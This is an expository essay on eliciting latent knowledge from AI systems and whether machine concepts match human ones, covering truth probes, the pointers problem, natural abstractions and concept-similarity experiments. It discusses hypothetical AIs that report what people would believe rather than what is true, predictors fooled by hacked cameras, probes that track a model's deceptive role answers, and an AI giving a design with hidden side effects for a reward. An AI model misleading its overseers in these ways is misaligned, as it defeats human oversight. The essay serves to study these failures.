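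Having a second system translate the English back into Klingon wouldn't show that the English is correct. The two systems could learn a private code in which the war speech stands for the recipe, and the second would then reproduce the original word for word.

Wentworth's essay on alignment as translation describes the same difficulty with instructions. People can't spell out everything they want in terms of the machine's model, and before the machine can translate for them, they have to get across the instruction "translate what I mean". Wentworth compares this to teaching English to Korean speakers by pointing at trees and saying "tree" when they have no idea that they are in a language lesson. The pupils can't translate the request "please learn this language" for the teacher, but once they understand it, they can learn most of the rest from examples.

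The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought that an imperfect first translation could be enough. People could restrict an early system to slow, reversible actions, which he guessed would eliminate about 95% of the problems. They could then use that system to help design one that eliminates 99%, and continue from there. If an attempt went wrong, they would unplug the system and start again.

Wentworth replied that a dictionary that is 95% accurate doesn't help anyone find its errors. An English speaker who uses it to ask a Korean friend for help might mean "What should I say to convey this?" but ask "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" The two questions would get nearly the same answers until a case came up where the difference mattered. If the available data determine a quantity only to within 5%, clever processing won't reduce the error, and reducing it requires some other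 source of truth.

Shah's source of truth was trials, in which you do something and see whether the result is what you wanted. Wentworth objected that the remaining errors are rare by construction, so trials will seldom reveal them. He also suspected that each round of improvement would achieve less than the last, so the process might never fix the rare errors. Shah's intuition was that it would, though he admitted he had no good arguments for this. Whether trials help seems to depend on the kind of error. The park ranger with the wolf detector gets alerts about empty, snowy fields and soon learns that something is wrong. The owner of the vault sees a diamond on her screen whether the plan succeeded or failed, so she would learn nothing from repeating the trial.

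Quine would have doubted that there is always a right translation to find. His linguist might try to rule out "undetached rabbit part" as a meaning of "gavagai" by pointing first to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai. If the speaker says yes, that supports "rabbit" only if the linguist has translated "the same" correctly. If that expression means "part of the same rabbit as", the answer fits "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because the change in one dictionary entry makes up for the change in the other. Quine concluded that two complete dictionaries could fit everything the speakers ever say or do and still disagree, with no fact to decide between them.

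Researchers can examine a neural network's internal state as well as its answers, which gives them evidence that Quine's linguist lacked. Christiano and colleagues say they would feel confident that a machine knows about the hacked camera if, among other things, some feature of its computation reliably tracks the hacking and improves its predictions. Such evidence rules out many dictionaries that fit the answers, but somebody still has to decide whether the feature means "hacked" or something that nearly always accompanies hacking.

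A training method that relies only on the teacher's marks doesn't use this evidence, which leaves the reporter a lot of freedom in how it interprets words. In logic, a model of a set of sentences assigns objects to names and relations to verbs so that all the sentences are true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has a model, and whole numbers can serve as its objects. Suppose a teacher has marked 1,000 sentences about the vault as true. A reporter could let "diamond" refer to whichever of the predictor's millions of numbers make those sentences true, even if those numbers track the eggs in the staff kitchen.

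More sentences would expose many of these accidental dictionaries, but not a reporter that first predicts what the teacher would say and then builds a dictionary to match. That reporter's answers always agree with its dictionary, so requiring the two to be consistent can't exclude it. One possible response is to train the reporter on the work of specialists who take networks apart, starting with questions about small pieces and moving on to larger ones. Its score would then depend on what the pieces do. However, it would also learn the specialists' systematic mistakes, and the plan only works if specialists can already explain the pieces.

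### Looking for truth in the activations

Several groups have tried to bypass human judgements and find a network's representation of truth directly, mostly with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results to score how likely a statement is to be true. It is hard to find the right weights without relying on people's answers.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used logic in place of labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to the two versions. Training looks for the weights that minimise

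(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a total of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, and they stayed accurate even when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers.

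However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that features other than truth also satisfy the formula. Suppose the prompt mentions a character, Alice, who has an opinion on each question. Exactly one of "yes" and "no" agrees with Alice, so a probe that detects agreement with her can also give 0.95 and 0.05. Contrast-consistent search tends to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. "What a person would believe" also satisfies the formula, so the method can't by itself rule out the human simulator.

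Other early results were more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models deliberately trained to make certain errors. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes recovered the correct answers from the models' activations even when their output was wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained with limited supervision generalise reasonably well, including from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions.

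In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both with tools that inspect the model's internals and with methods that use only its outputs, so the result doesn't show that looking inside was necessary. The experiment is a proof of concept, and an easier case than the hacked camera because anyone can recognise the word once it is recovered.

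In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier experiments had used unusually convenient data. Truth was the most prominent feature, the training sets contained about as many true statements as false ones, and every question had an answer the model could give. They removed these conveniences one at a time and tested prompting methods and probes on two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They trained one probe according to the plan for the vault reporter, using easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger in the hope that it would also work on hard ones.

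The first test used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution and a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because the model represents those features less prominently. For political claims from a fact-checking website, the prompt asked whether each claim was factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception was a group of probes that combined many directions in the activations.

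*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* had already reported an extreme case of this problem. Its authors decided that the better of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their method, which searches for labels that are consistent and predict one another, did no better than guessing, because consistency could not reveal a preference that only the authors knew.

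The second test of Canavan and colleagues is closer to the vault example, because break-ins are rare there and most training scenes would be harmless. The methods had to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. Almost every method had an AUC of 0.75 or lower, where guessing would give 0.5. The probe trained on number comparisons did best, with 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Oddly, some probes did as well or better on the mathematics problems when every solution in the training set was wrong.

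In the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean equal confidence about both. None of the methods that worked without the right answers reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematical solutions well.

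Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, helped on some tests, but no method was reliable across all of them. The results don't cover methods that retrain the whole model, or models that deliberately interfere with the probe, and some of the data sets are artificial. Still, the results weaken the case for trusting a probe just because it did well on a standard benchmark. Where people lack the answers, as with the hacked camera, they would see no sign that a bad probe was failing.

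We also can't be sure what a successful probe measures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to models playing people from earlier eras, and cautions that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds instead of what the model believes. A claim that people once held, such as that bad air causes flu, is false but sounds plausible. A second probe, trained to separate such claims from ones that were false even by the era's standards, had a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. This is some evidence that the two probes measure different things.

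*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper asks each question five times and drops any that the assistant gets wrong. It then tests whether eight earlier probes, and one of its own, can still find that belief while the model plays a character who contradicts it. Dropping the wrong answers ensures that there is knowledge to find, but it limits the test to facts people can check.

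*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a fault in how researchers train such probes that closely resembles the case of the two reporters. In its experiments, a language model plays a game in which its role determines the answer it should give. With an ally, it should give the true answer, so a probe trained only on ally games can't distinguish "true" from "the answer the model is supposed to give". When the role requires a false answer, the probe still tracks the truth in the network's middle layers, but its readings flip in later layers. A researcher who looked only at the later layers might conclude that the network no longer represented the truth, when the probe was instead tracking the answer the model was supposed to give.

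The paper recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive cases whenever labelled deceptive cases exist. To get such cases for the vault, somebody would have to stage break-ins and record what really happened. The owner can stage a break-in that uses a photograph taped over the lens or a looped video, but not one that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows. To detect that kind of attack, she would have to rely on the probe generalising from tricks she understands.

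## Whether a machine can represent concepts that exist only in human minds

The vault's owner and the AI that guards it can both represent a diamond, but many other things people want to ask about are harder to find in the world. No instrument detects the value of a banknote or the obligation in a promise, and a list of every atom in a hospital ward would not include pain. If a machine has no representation that matches such a concept, even an honest translator can't use the word for it correctly.

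### Pain, money and ghosts

Some of these concepts are about inner experience, some hold only because people agree that they do, and some refer to nothing. A machine would need different things to represent each kind.

Pain and embarrassment are inner experiences. A machine can represent the causes of embarrassment and its effects, such as a blush or a hasty change of subject, without ever being embarrassed. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines an AI that understands physics and neuroscience far better than people do but has no first-person experience. He compares it to the colour scientist in the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. Conitzer thinks the lack of first-person experience could make it much harder for the AI to act as people would like.

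Translating a concept may not require having the experience it describes. The colour scientist, who has never seen red, could use instruments to learn which tomatoes look red to her visitors and tell them correctly. A machine that reports on a patient's pain needs an internal state that is present when she is in pain and absent when she isn't, even if she hides or fakes it. Nobody knows whether a machine could get those cases right without feeling pain itself, and only the patient can check its answers.

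Money, promises and chess pieces exist by convention. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that a player who calls a piece of wood a pawn is committing to rules for whatever plays that part, even a bottle cap, rather than naming that particular object. To represent a pawn, a machine therefore needs to represent the rules and the fact that the players follow them. To represent money, it needs to model what people expect one another to accept. None of this requires inner experience. AlphaZero's network represents check, which suggests that a machine can represent such concepts for at least one game.

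Ghosts don't exist, so an accurate model of the world has no state that corresponds to "there is a ghost upstairs". A machine can still represent what people believe about ghosts, for example that they walk through walls.

### Using a concept and modelling someone who uses it

People who ask whether a machine "has" a concept may be asking whether it can use the concept in its own predictions and decisions, whether it can model a person who uses the concept, or whether it holds the concept where an outsider could find it, such as in one direction of its activations.

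An estate agent who doesn't believe in ghosts might work in a village where most people do. She knows that one family won't view a house where somebody drowned, and that a blessing from the priest adds a little to the price. She models her customers' concept of a haunted house well enough to make a living, but she doesn't use it herself, so when a floorboard creaks in an empty house, she blames the heating.

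A program trained on the village's sales could have the same ability in a form nobody can find. It might predict each refusal from thousands of small weights on dates, streets and surnames, with no single number that rises when the villagers consider a house haunted.

*The AI is the model* suggests that locating a concept may be hard even in principle. Its author, Charlie, gives the example of wanting to go to the gym. An AI that predicts the world from atoms would have to find that wish among them, but no particular arrangement of atoms is the wish. Someone has to choose a level of description at which Charlie has wishes, and Charlie denies that any one level is the true one.

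### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that this difficulty affects most of what people value. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. They care about the things themselves, so they want strangers to be happy, not merely to look happy.

Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses whichever action has the best expected results, where "best" depends on latent variables in her world-model. Even she would be hard to help:

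- Her latent variables may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world. Wentworth's examples are ghosts and perpetual motion machines.
- She may never estimate some of them. She can value the happiness of people she will never hear of, because choosing between two actions only requires her to consider what the actions change.
- Her observations may not determine them. If her brother disappeared ten years ago, she may hope that he is living happily somewhere and never find out. A forged letter from him would raise her estimate without making the hope come true.

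His main illustration is an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a country the news seldom covers, and most of the pictures don't show it. People rank a world lower only when they happen to see mass graves, so the AI learns that they object to mass graves in the news. It has learned to satisfy people's estimates, much as the human simulator learns to predict their conclusions.

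Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could foresee the results. They often can't, and some actions might not fit into their world-models, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a medieval farmer's. The AI's designers therefore face a dilemma, because an AI that plans with a person's world-model repeats her mistakes about the world, while a better model may not contain the variables that her values depend on.

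Some concepts seem to carry over. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different world-model could recognise trees, because the pattern recurs all over the Earth and examining one tree reveals something about others. But he thinks a matching concept solves only part of the problem, because people still have to point to that concept and nothing else.

In an example of Wentworth's, an AI earns a reward whenever a man presses a button, and he promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he means and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pressed the button. A critic replied that this is a separate problem of motivation, because the AI has the right concept but fails to act on it. However, a translator can fail in the same way if its network contains the right concept but its answers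 depend on a different one.

### Losing a concept

Wentworth also asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts when there are none. A widower might burn incense every evening so that his wife's ghost will be at peace, and then become convinced that ghosts don't exist. Most of his values would survive, because his love for his children, for example, never depended on ghosts. It is less clear whether he would still value burning incense. He might find it pointless, or realise that he also burned it to remember her, or because the neighbours expected it.

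An Alignment Forum entry on the *ontological crisis* gives the similar case of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild her preferences to suit a new view of life. Nine years before Wentworth's essay, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described how this could happen to a machine. If an agent's goal refers to things in its world-model and the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. The agent can't plan how to achieve the goal until it settles what the goal now means.

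De Blanc's solution, as Colthurst (2013) summarises it, maps one model to the other by comparing what the agent's actions do in each. Suppose a robot represents a corridor as three positions and is trying to reach the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. In the old model, the right-hand end was the only place where "move right" had no effect. Position 5 has that property in the new model, so the robot now heads there. Christiano's later test, which turns a camera in both world-models and compares the results, relies on a similar idea.

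The same method could go wrong for the widower. In his old world-model, burning incense calmed his wife's restless ghost, while in his new one it calms him. A map based on the effects of actions might therefore match "my wife is at peace" with "I am at peace". A sedative would then serve his goal as well as incense, though he might well disagree. Some alignment researchers argue that no fixed rule can settle such cases and that an AI should instead learn how people themselves want to revise their concepts, as they have often done before.

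### Why different learners might reach the same concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads very different learners to many of the same concepts. As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before they hear it. They also point out that researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks and can merge separately trained networks into one that works. Their theorem gives a reason to expect some of a network's concepts to match people's, but how closely they match has to be measured.

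The theorem applies to variables called natural latents, such as the temperature of a gas. If a model matches a person's predictions about two distant portions of the gas and explains everything that connects the two portions, it must determine the temperature.

If each portion alone reveals the temperature, the portions share that information. A model that explains everything they share must contain the information in its latent variables, because there is no other place for it.

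The same reasoning explains why the guarantee fails for a concept that can't be inferred from one of the portions. Another observer could use that portion's complete state as a latent variable, because it accounts for everything the two portions have in common, but the observer couldn't infer the concept from it.

In a worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Either batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the other, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for someone who has seen neither batch. A second observer represents only the coin's bias and never thinks about which side came up more often. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was, so this observer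 could learn to use the phrase "mostly heads" almost perfectly.

Wentworth and Lorell also offer an intuition, though not a theorem, for why learners that can work out natural latents would tend to use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two parts of the world have in common, so a system with limited capacity should tend to keep it.

The theorem doesn't exclude concepts that depend on people. Suppose you show the same banknote to shopkeepers in two distant towns. You can tell from either shopkeeper's reaction whether the note is money, and once you know that, you can learn little more about one reaction from the other. These two conditions hold only roughly, but a machine that predicts both reactions and explains what connects them should be able to work out whether the note is money.

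A ghost story that everyone in a village tells the same way would also meet the conditions. The machine would need to represent the story, though not a ghost. But if a patient hides her pain so that it shows in neither her face nor her medical chart, the theorem doesn't guarantee a match.

### Why a capable system's concepts might be alien

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, to this hypothesis. He quotes Yudkowsky's view that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and that its thoughts probably wouldn't translate well into human ones. Yudkowsky was writing about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but meant the point to apply to more capable systems too.

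*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to expect that AGI will learn concepts humans lack. There may be many ways to divide up the world, and ours reflect human needs and human brains. Better concepts may exist for hard scientific questions, and a system built to answer them would benefit from developing those concepts. The world may also be so unlike our picture of it that models resemble ours less as they become more accurate. New concepts can take a lot of computation to use, as calculating a cannonball's flight from quantum mechanics would, but according to the essay, this should matter less as systems become more advanced.

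Some concepts may not drift, according to the essay. People still recognise dogs in much the same way as the ancient Greeks did, even though physicists have replaced the Greeks' basic concepts of physics. A machine that had learned to recognise dogs by the features people use might never find a better way.

In a reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky disagrees about which human concepts an AI is likely to share. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts related to action, and the most in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't in the environment, and an AI with no notion of effort might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He allows that this concept may be general enough for an AI to have a match,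 but he considers human values heavily reflective.

Another participant in the discussion listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't reflective in this sense. If that is right, a machine can probably represent conventions such as marriage, because they depend on what people do and expect of one another, which a machine can learn about from outside. It may have more trouble representing inner experience, and the discussion also points out that much of what people value is a matter of being happy, sad or in pain.

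One objection is that even reflective concepts are facts about people, which an AI can learn like any other facts. A person could in principle learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand without relying on what they find easy themselves. Another participant expects AI systems that predict people efficiently to represent human values fairly explicitly, because predicting people takes little computation when they are treated as pursuing goals. This seems right for values that show up in behaviour, but the argument applies less well to feelings that people keep to themselves.

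Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts at about 10–20%. In that case, he thinks, nearly every technical approach to alignment fails, and interpretability offers at best rough correlations that break down in new situations. This could happen even if human concepts can be translated into the machine's terms, because people would need great precision to convey a very long translation.

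Yudkowsky suspects that the disagreement is more about whether training can reliably direct an AI towards a concept, even when a match exists. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either.

### Whether conversation requires shared concepts

One reader of the exchange objected that an AI able to converse with people must already model human concepts. The AI might use stranger concepts most of the time and switch to human ones when someone asks it a question, just as a physicist can solve a school mechanics problem without quantum theory.

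Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, replied by describing an AI that simulates the whole world in terms of quantum fields, the basic entities of modern physics. To answer a question, it could simulate the result of each sound its loudspeaker can make, then make the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could predict which answers the examiner will mark as correct without working out what the questions mean. Like the estate agent, it predicts what people will do without using their concepts, and it doesn't even need the concept of a person.

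The reader asked why this should matter if the answers are just as good, since an AI told to improve a company in a way its owners would accept could predict what they would count as "the company" and as "accepting". Another participant replied that this works only while there are people to predict. An AI that has learned to match a philosopher's opinions may be predicting the sound waves in one part of his room, or the memory of a computer that stores his books. The difference appears only when he leaves the room or somebody clears the memory, and nobody is checking the AI's answers by then.

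The quantum-field AI would need an impossible amount of computation, as its defenders admit. A real system has to predict people with far less, and using people's own concepts is an obvious way to do that. Language models therefore probably share some human concepts. But fluent conversation is weak evidence that a model has any particular concept, because it could predict what people say about pain without representing which of them are in pain.

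A commenter who signs as Keith argued that an AI with completely alien concepts would be harmless. It couldn't understand our physics books, so it would have to rediscover science through slow experiments, perhaps over centuries, and people could unplug it in the meantime. If it understood enough to use the books, it could use that understanding to learn our values too. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI's concepts would be completely alien, but a weak one against Yudkowsky's version. An AI could share the concept of an electron, use every physics textbook, and still have no concept that matches "easy to understand".

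Conitzer raises a further difficulty. Even a machine that understands all our concepts may have options that those concepts don't fit. He imagines people whose goals come from ants. These people get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have forbidden this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

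In another of his stories, people may only answer the ants' questions. The people can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease to them, and a fungus kills many of the ants. Christiano's defence of translation relies on people noticing consequences they understand. These ants could notice the deaths, but no answer they could understand would help them stop the fungus.

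Conitzer admits that the comparison may be too pessimistic, because people can keep learning through language and culture. But he doubts that this would be enough for us to understand a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ant's.

### What a translator would have to do

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, most everyday concepts have a fairly short entry in the correspondence between human concepts and the machine's. A penalty on complexity would then be more likely to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Researchers would have good reason to keep looking for a concept such as "money", though they would still have to show that they had found it and not a neighbouring variable such as "printed by a bank".

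If Yudkowsky is right, a translator might be able to translate "electron" and perhaps "diamond", but it would have no ready match for "a plan we would approve of after careful thought". It would have to build that concept from whatever the machine represents about people. Much of that information would also help predict what people will say, so the human simulator would be harder to avoid.

A model of people's judgments suits some questions better than others. A banknote is money mostly because people would accept it, so a model of people is the right place to look, provided that those people can recognize a forgery. A correct answer to the widower's question about his wife's ghost would report that nothing matches the word "ghost" and perhaps go on to discuss what he hoped the incense would do. Predicting an observer's judgment is the wrong method for pain. A nurse may conclude that a quiet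 patient is comfortable when the patient is hiding her pain, and a translator that repeats the nurse's conclusion is useless to that patient.

The two views also differ on how long a good translator would last. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the worry that a system might suddenly develop new concepts that break a working translator. Wentworth and Lorell give some reason for hope where natural latents exist. If a new model makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and explains everything that connects them, it must still determine the old natural latents, although people may have to find them again. Other concepts have no such guarantee, so people would have to retest the translator whenever the system learned something important.

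## How closely models' concepts match people's in experiments

The natural abstraction hypothesis and Yudkowsky's view lead to different guesses about how many of a model's concepts people would recognise. Researchers can partly check these guesses by giving models the same tests psychologists give people. So far, models agree with people fairly well about everyday objects and how pleasant or exciting a word is. They agree less about touch and movement, and much less when they describe an abstract idea in their own words.

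### Three ways to measure a match

In an odd-one-out test, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which leaves the pair they find most alike. *VICE* (2022), a paper on analysing such answers, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. A widely used collection of 1,854 objects makes about 1.06 billion different triples. Researchers can't test them all, so they collect a few million answers and fit a statistical model that predicts the rest.

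The statistical model gives each object a score of zero or more on each of several dozen dimensions, such as "metallic". To find the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. If s(i, j) is the similarity of objects i and j, the probability that people pair them and reject k is

P(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k))]

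Suppose the similarity is 2 for suit and car, 1 for suit and flamingo, and 0 for flamingo and car. People then pair the suit with the car 67% of the time, the suit with the flamingo 24% of the time, and the flamingo with the car 9% of the time.

Feature ratings are simpler. People rate a word on a scale, for example by how strongly they experience a flower through smell, and a model rates the same word. Researchers correlate the two sets of ratings over thousands of words. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Some studies correlate only the rank order of the ratings.

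A third method compares whole arrangements of concepts. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out that people might rate both pasta and roses as strong-smelling but still consider pasta more like noodles than like roses, because they also consider taste and appearance. Researchers therefore treat each word's ratings as a point in space, measure the distance between every two points, and put the distances in a similarity matrix. They make one matrix for people and one for the model, then correlate the two.

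In an invented example, a person's ratings of pasta and roses on a scale from 0 to 5 differ by 3 for smell and 4 for taste, so the distance between the two concepts is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

| | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta (smell, taste) | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Noodles (smell, taste) | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 2, 5 |
| Roses (smell, taste) | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 4, 1 |
| Distance from pasta to noodles | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
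| Distance from pasta to roses | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Distance from noodles to roses | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Rank correlation with the person's distances | | 1 | 0.5 |

Model B places pasta closer to roses than to noodles, so its correlation is only 0.5. In an odd-one-out test, it would pick the noodles, while the person would pick the roses.

Model A gets a perfect score even though it swaps smell and taste. It rates roses as having a strong taste and no smell. The matrix doesn't show this because it contains only distances, and swapping the two features leaves every distance the same. Comparing the smell ratings directly gives a rank correlation of −0.87, which exposes the mistake. Xu and colleagues used both methods, but many studies of networks' internal states can compare only distances, because the numbers in an activation have no labels.

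### Everyday objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from models about the 1,854 objects and fitted 66 interpretable dimensions to them. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images, and the dimensions included "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The objects formed clusters similar to those in people's answers. The models' dimensions also corresponded to activity in several areas of the human brain, including one that responds to faces and one that responds to places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts of objects have fundamental similarities to people's but are not identical.

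E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer family of open models that take in text and pictures, on 453,642 triples that people had judged. Guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time. Because people disagree with one another, even an ideal predictor would match only about 68.7%. The models matched 37–41% when they answered at once and 52–55% when they first reasoned step by step. The best result is about 62% of the way from guessing to the ideal predictor's score.

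With reasoning, the largest of the three models went from 37.1% to 55.4% on the same pictures, with the same weights. It is unlikely to have acquired human concepts in between, so a single score measures a model together with its instructions. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people's conceptual structure stays much the same across cultures, while language models' conceptual structure varies with the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) makes the claim in its title.

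A model can also make the same choice as a person for a different reason. A person may pair the suit with the car because people make both, while a model pairs them because both are expensive. Rane and colleagues make the same point about internal states, where a similar arrangement of concepts suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that a model uses those concepts as people do.

E and colleagues tried to work out people's reasons. They removed one of the 66 dimensions at a time from the statistical model of human answers and recalculated the probability of each choice. If "made by people" supplies 1.5 of the 2 points of similarity between the suit and the car, removing it lowers the probability of pairing them from 67% to 31%. They treated the dimension whose removal changed the probability most as the reason for the choice.

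They then had a language model write a short explanation based on that dimension for each triple, and trained Qwen3-VL on the explanations together with people's choices. Agreement rose to between 56% and 57% at all three model sizes. Without this training, telling the 4-billion-parameter model which dimension to use lowered its agreement from 53.4% to 49.0%. If the model had already applied the dimension as people do, the hint should not have lowered agreement, which suggests that the model sometimes reached the human answer in a different way. This evidence is indirect, because the dimension treated as a person's reason for a choice is inferred from a statistical model, and the person may well have had several reasons.

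These results all concern familiar things, and concepts that agree on those can still differ elsewhere. A child who groups animals by shape and a biologist who groups them by descent will agree about sparrows, trout and horses but disagree about whales. The AI guarding the vault could likewise sort diamonds, cameras and photographs exactly as its owner does, yet have no state that matches "the diamond is safe" when a thief uses a new trick. E and colleagues also acknowledge that their 66 dimensions mainly describe objects and may not cover the abstractions needed for mathematics.

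### Words, senses and movement

Xu and colleagues compared how people and four models rated about 4,442 words on 18 features. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two earlier studies with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, don't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, including awareness of the inside of one's own body, and five concern movements of body parts, such as the legs.

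They tested whether a model's ratings were as close to an individual person's as two people's ratings are to each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general features, they found no evidence that the model was further away. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six were GPT-4's. This may be partly because people write less about how their legs move than about whether something is pleasant.

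GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from pictures as well as text, had the largest advantage over their companies' text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, on features related to vision. The strength of a feature's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how visual a word is rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4.

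Pictures probably helped, but OpenAI and Google have published too little about the models to rule out other causes. Later evidence also makes this explanation less certain. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which also accepts pictures, and got a correlation of −0.08 for the same feature.

Wu and colleagues then trained that model further on people's ratings of words for the senses and movement. On a separate set of English words, the correlation between its similarity matrix and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead of English ones raised the English correlation to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English words and scores. The Dutch training covered only the senses, but it also raised the correlation for movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

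However, a copy trained in a question-and-answer format improved much less. When asked for ratings, it did no better than the original on five of the 11 features. A person who had learned what shouting involves could use that knowledge both to answer questions and to give ratings. Because the copy's training carried over poorly from questions to ratings, part of what the successful copies learned may be how people fill in the rating form.

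The instructions in these studies are also a problem. Xu and colleagues asked the models to rate "how arousing human beings think each word is". This is sensible if the aim is to reproduce human ratings, but it means the models were told to predict people's answers, which is what a human simulator does.

### Abstract ideas in a model's own words

Rating tests supply the features in advance, so they don't show which features models would come up with on their own. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to give four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

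Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations between words. For each noun, Chlapanis and colleagues compared the share of a model's answers in each category with the share of people's answers. Comparing only the overall shares would miss a model that mentions emotions as often as people do, but for the wrong nouns.

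The best model's correlation with people, averaged over the four categories, was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.91 between groups of people. When people re-sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01, so errors by the model that sorted the answers can't explain the gap.

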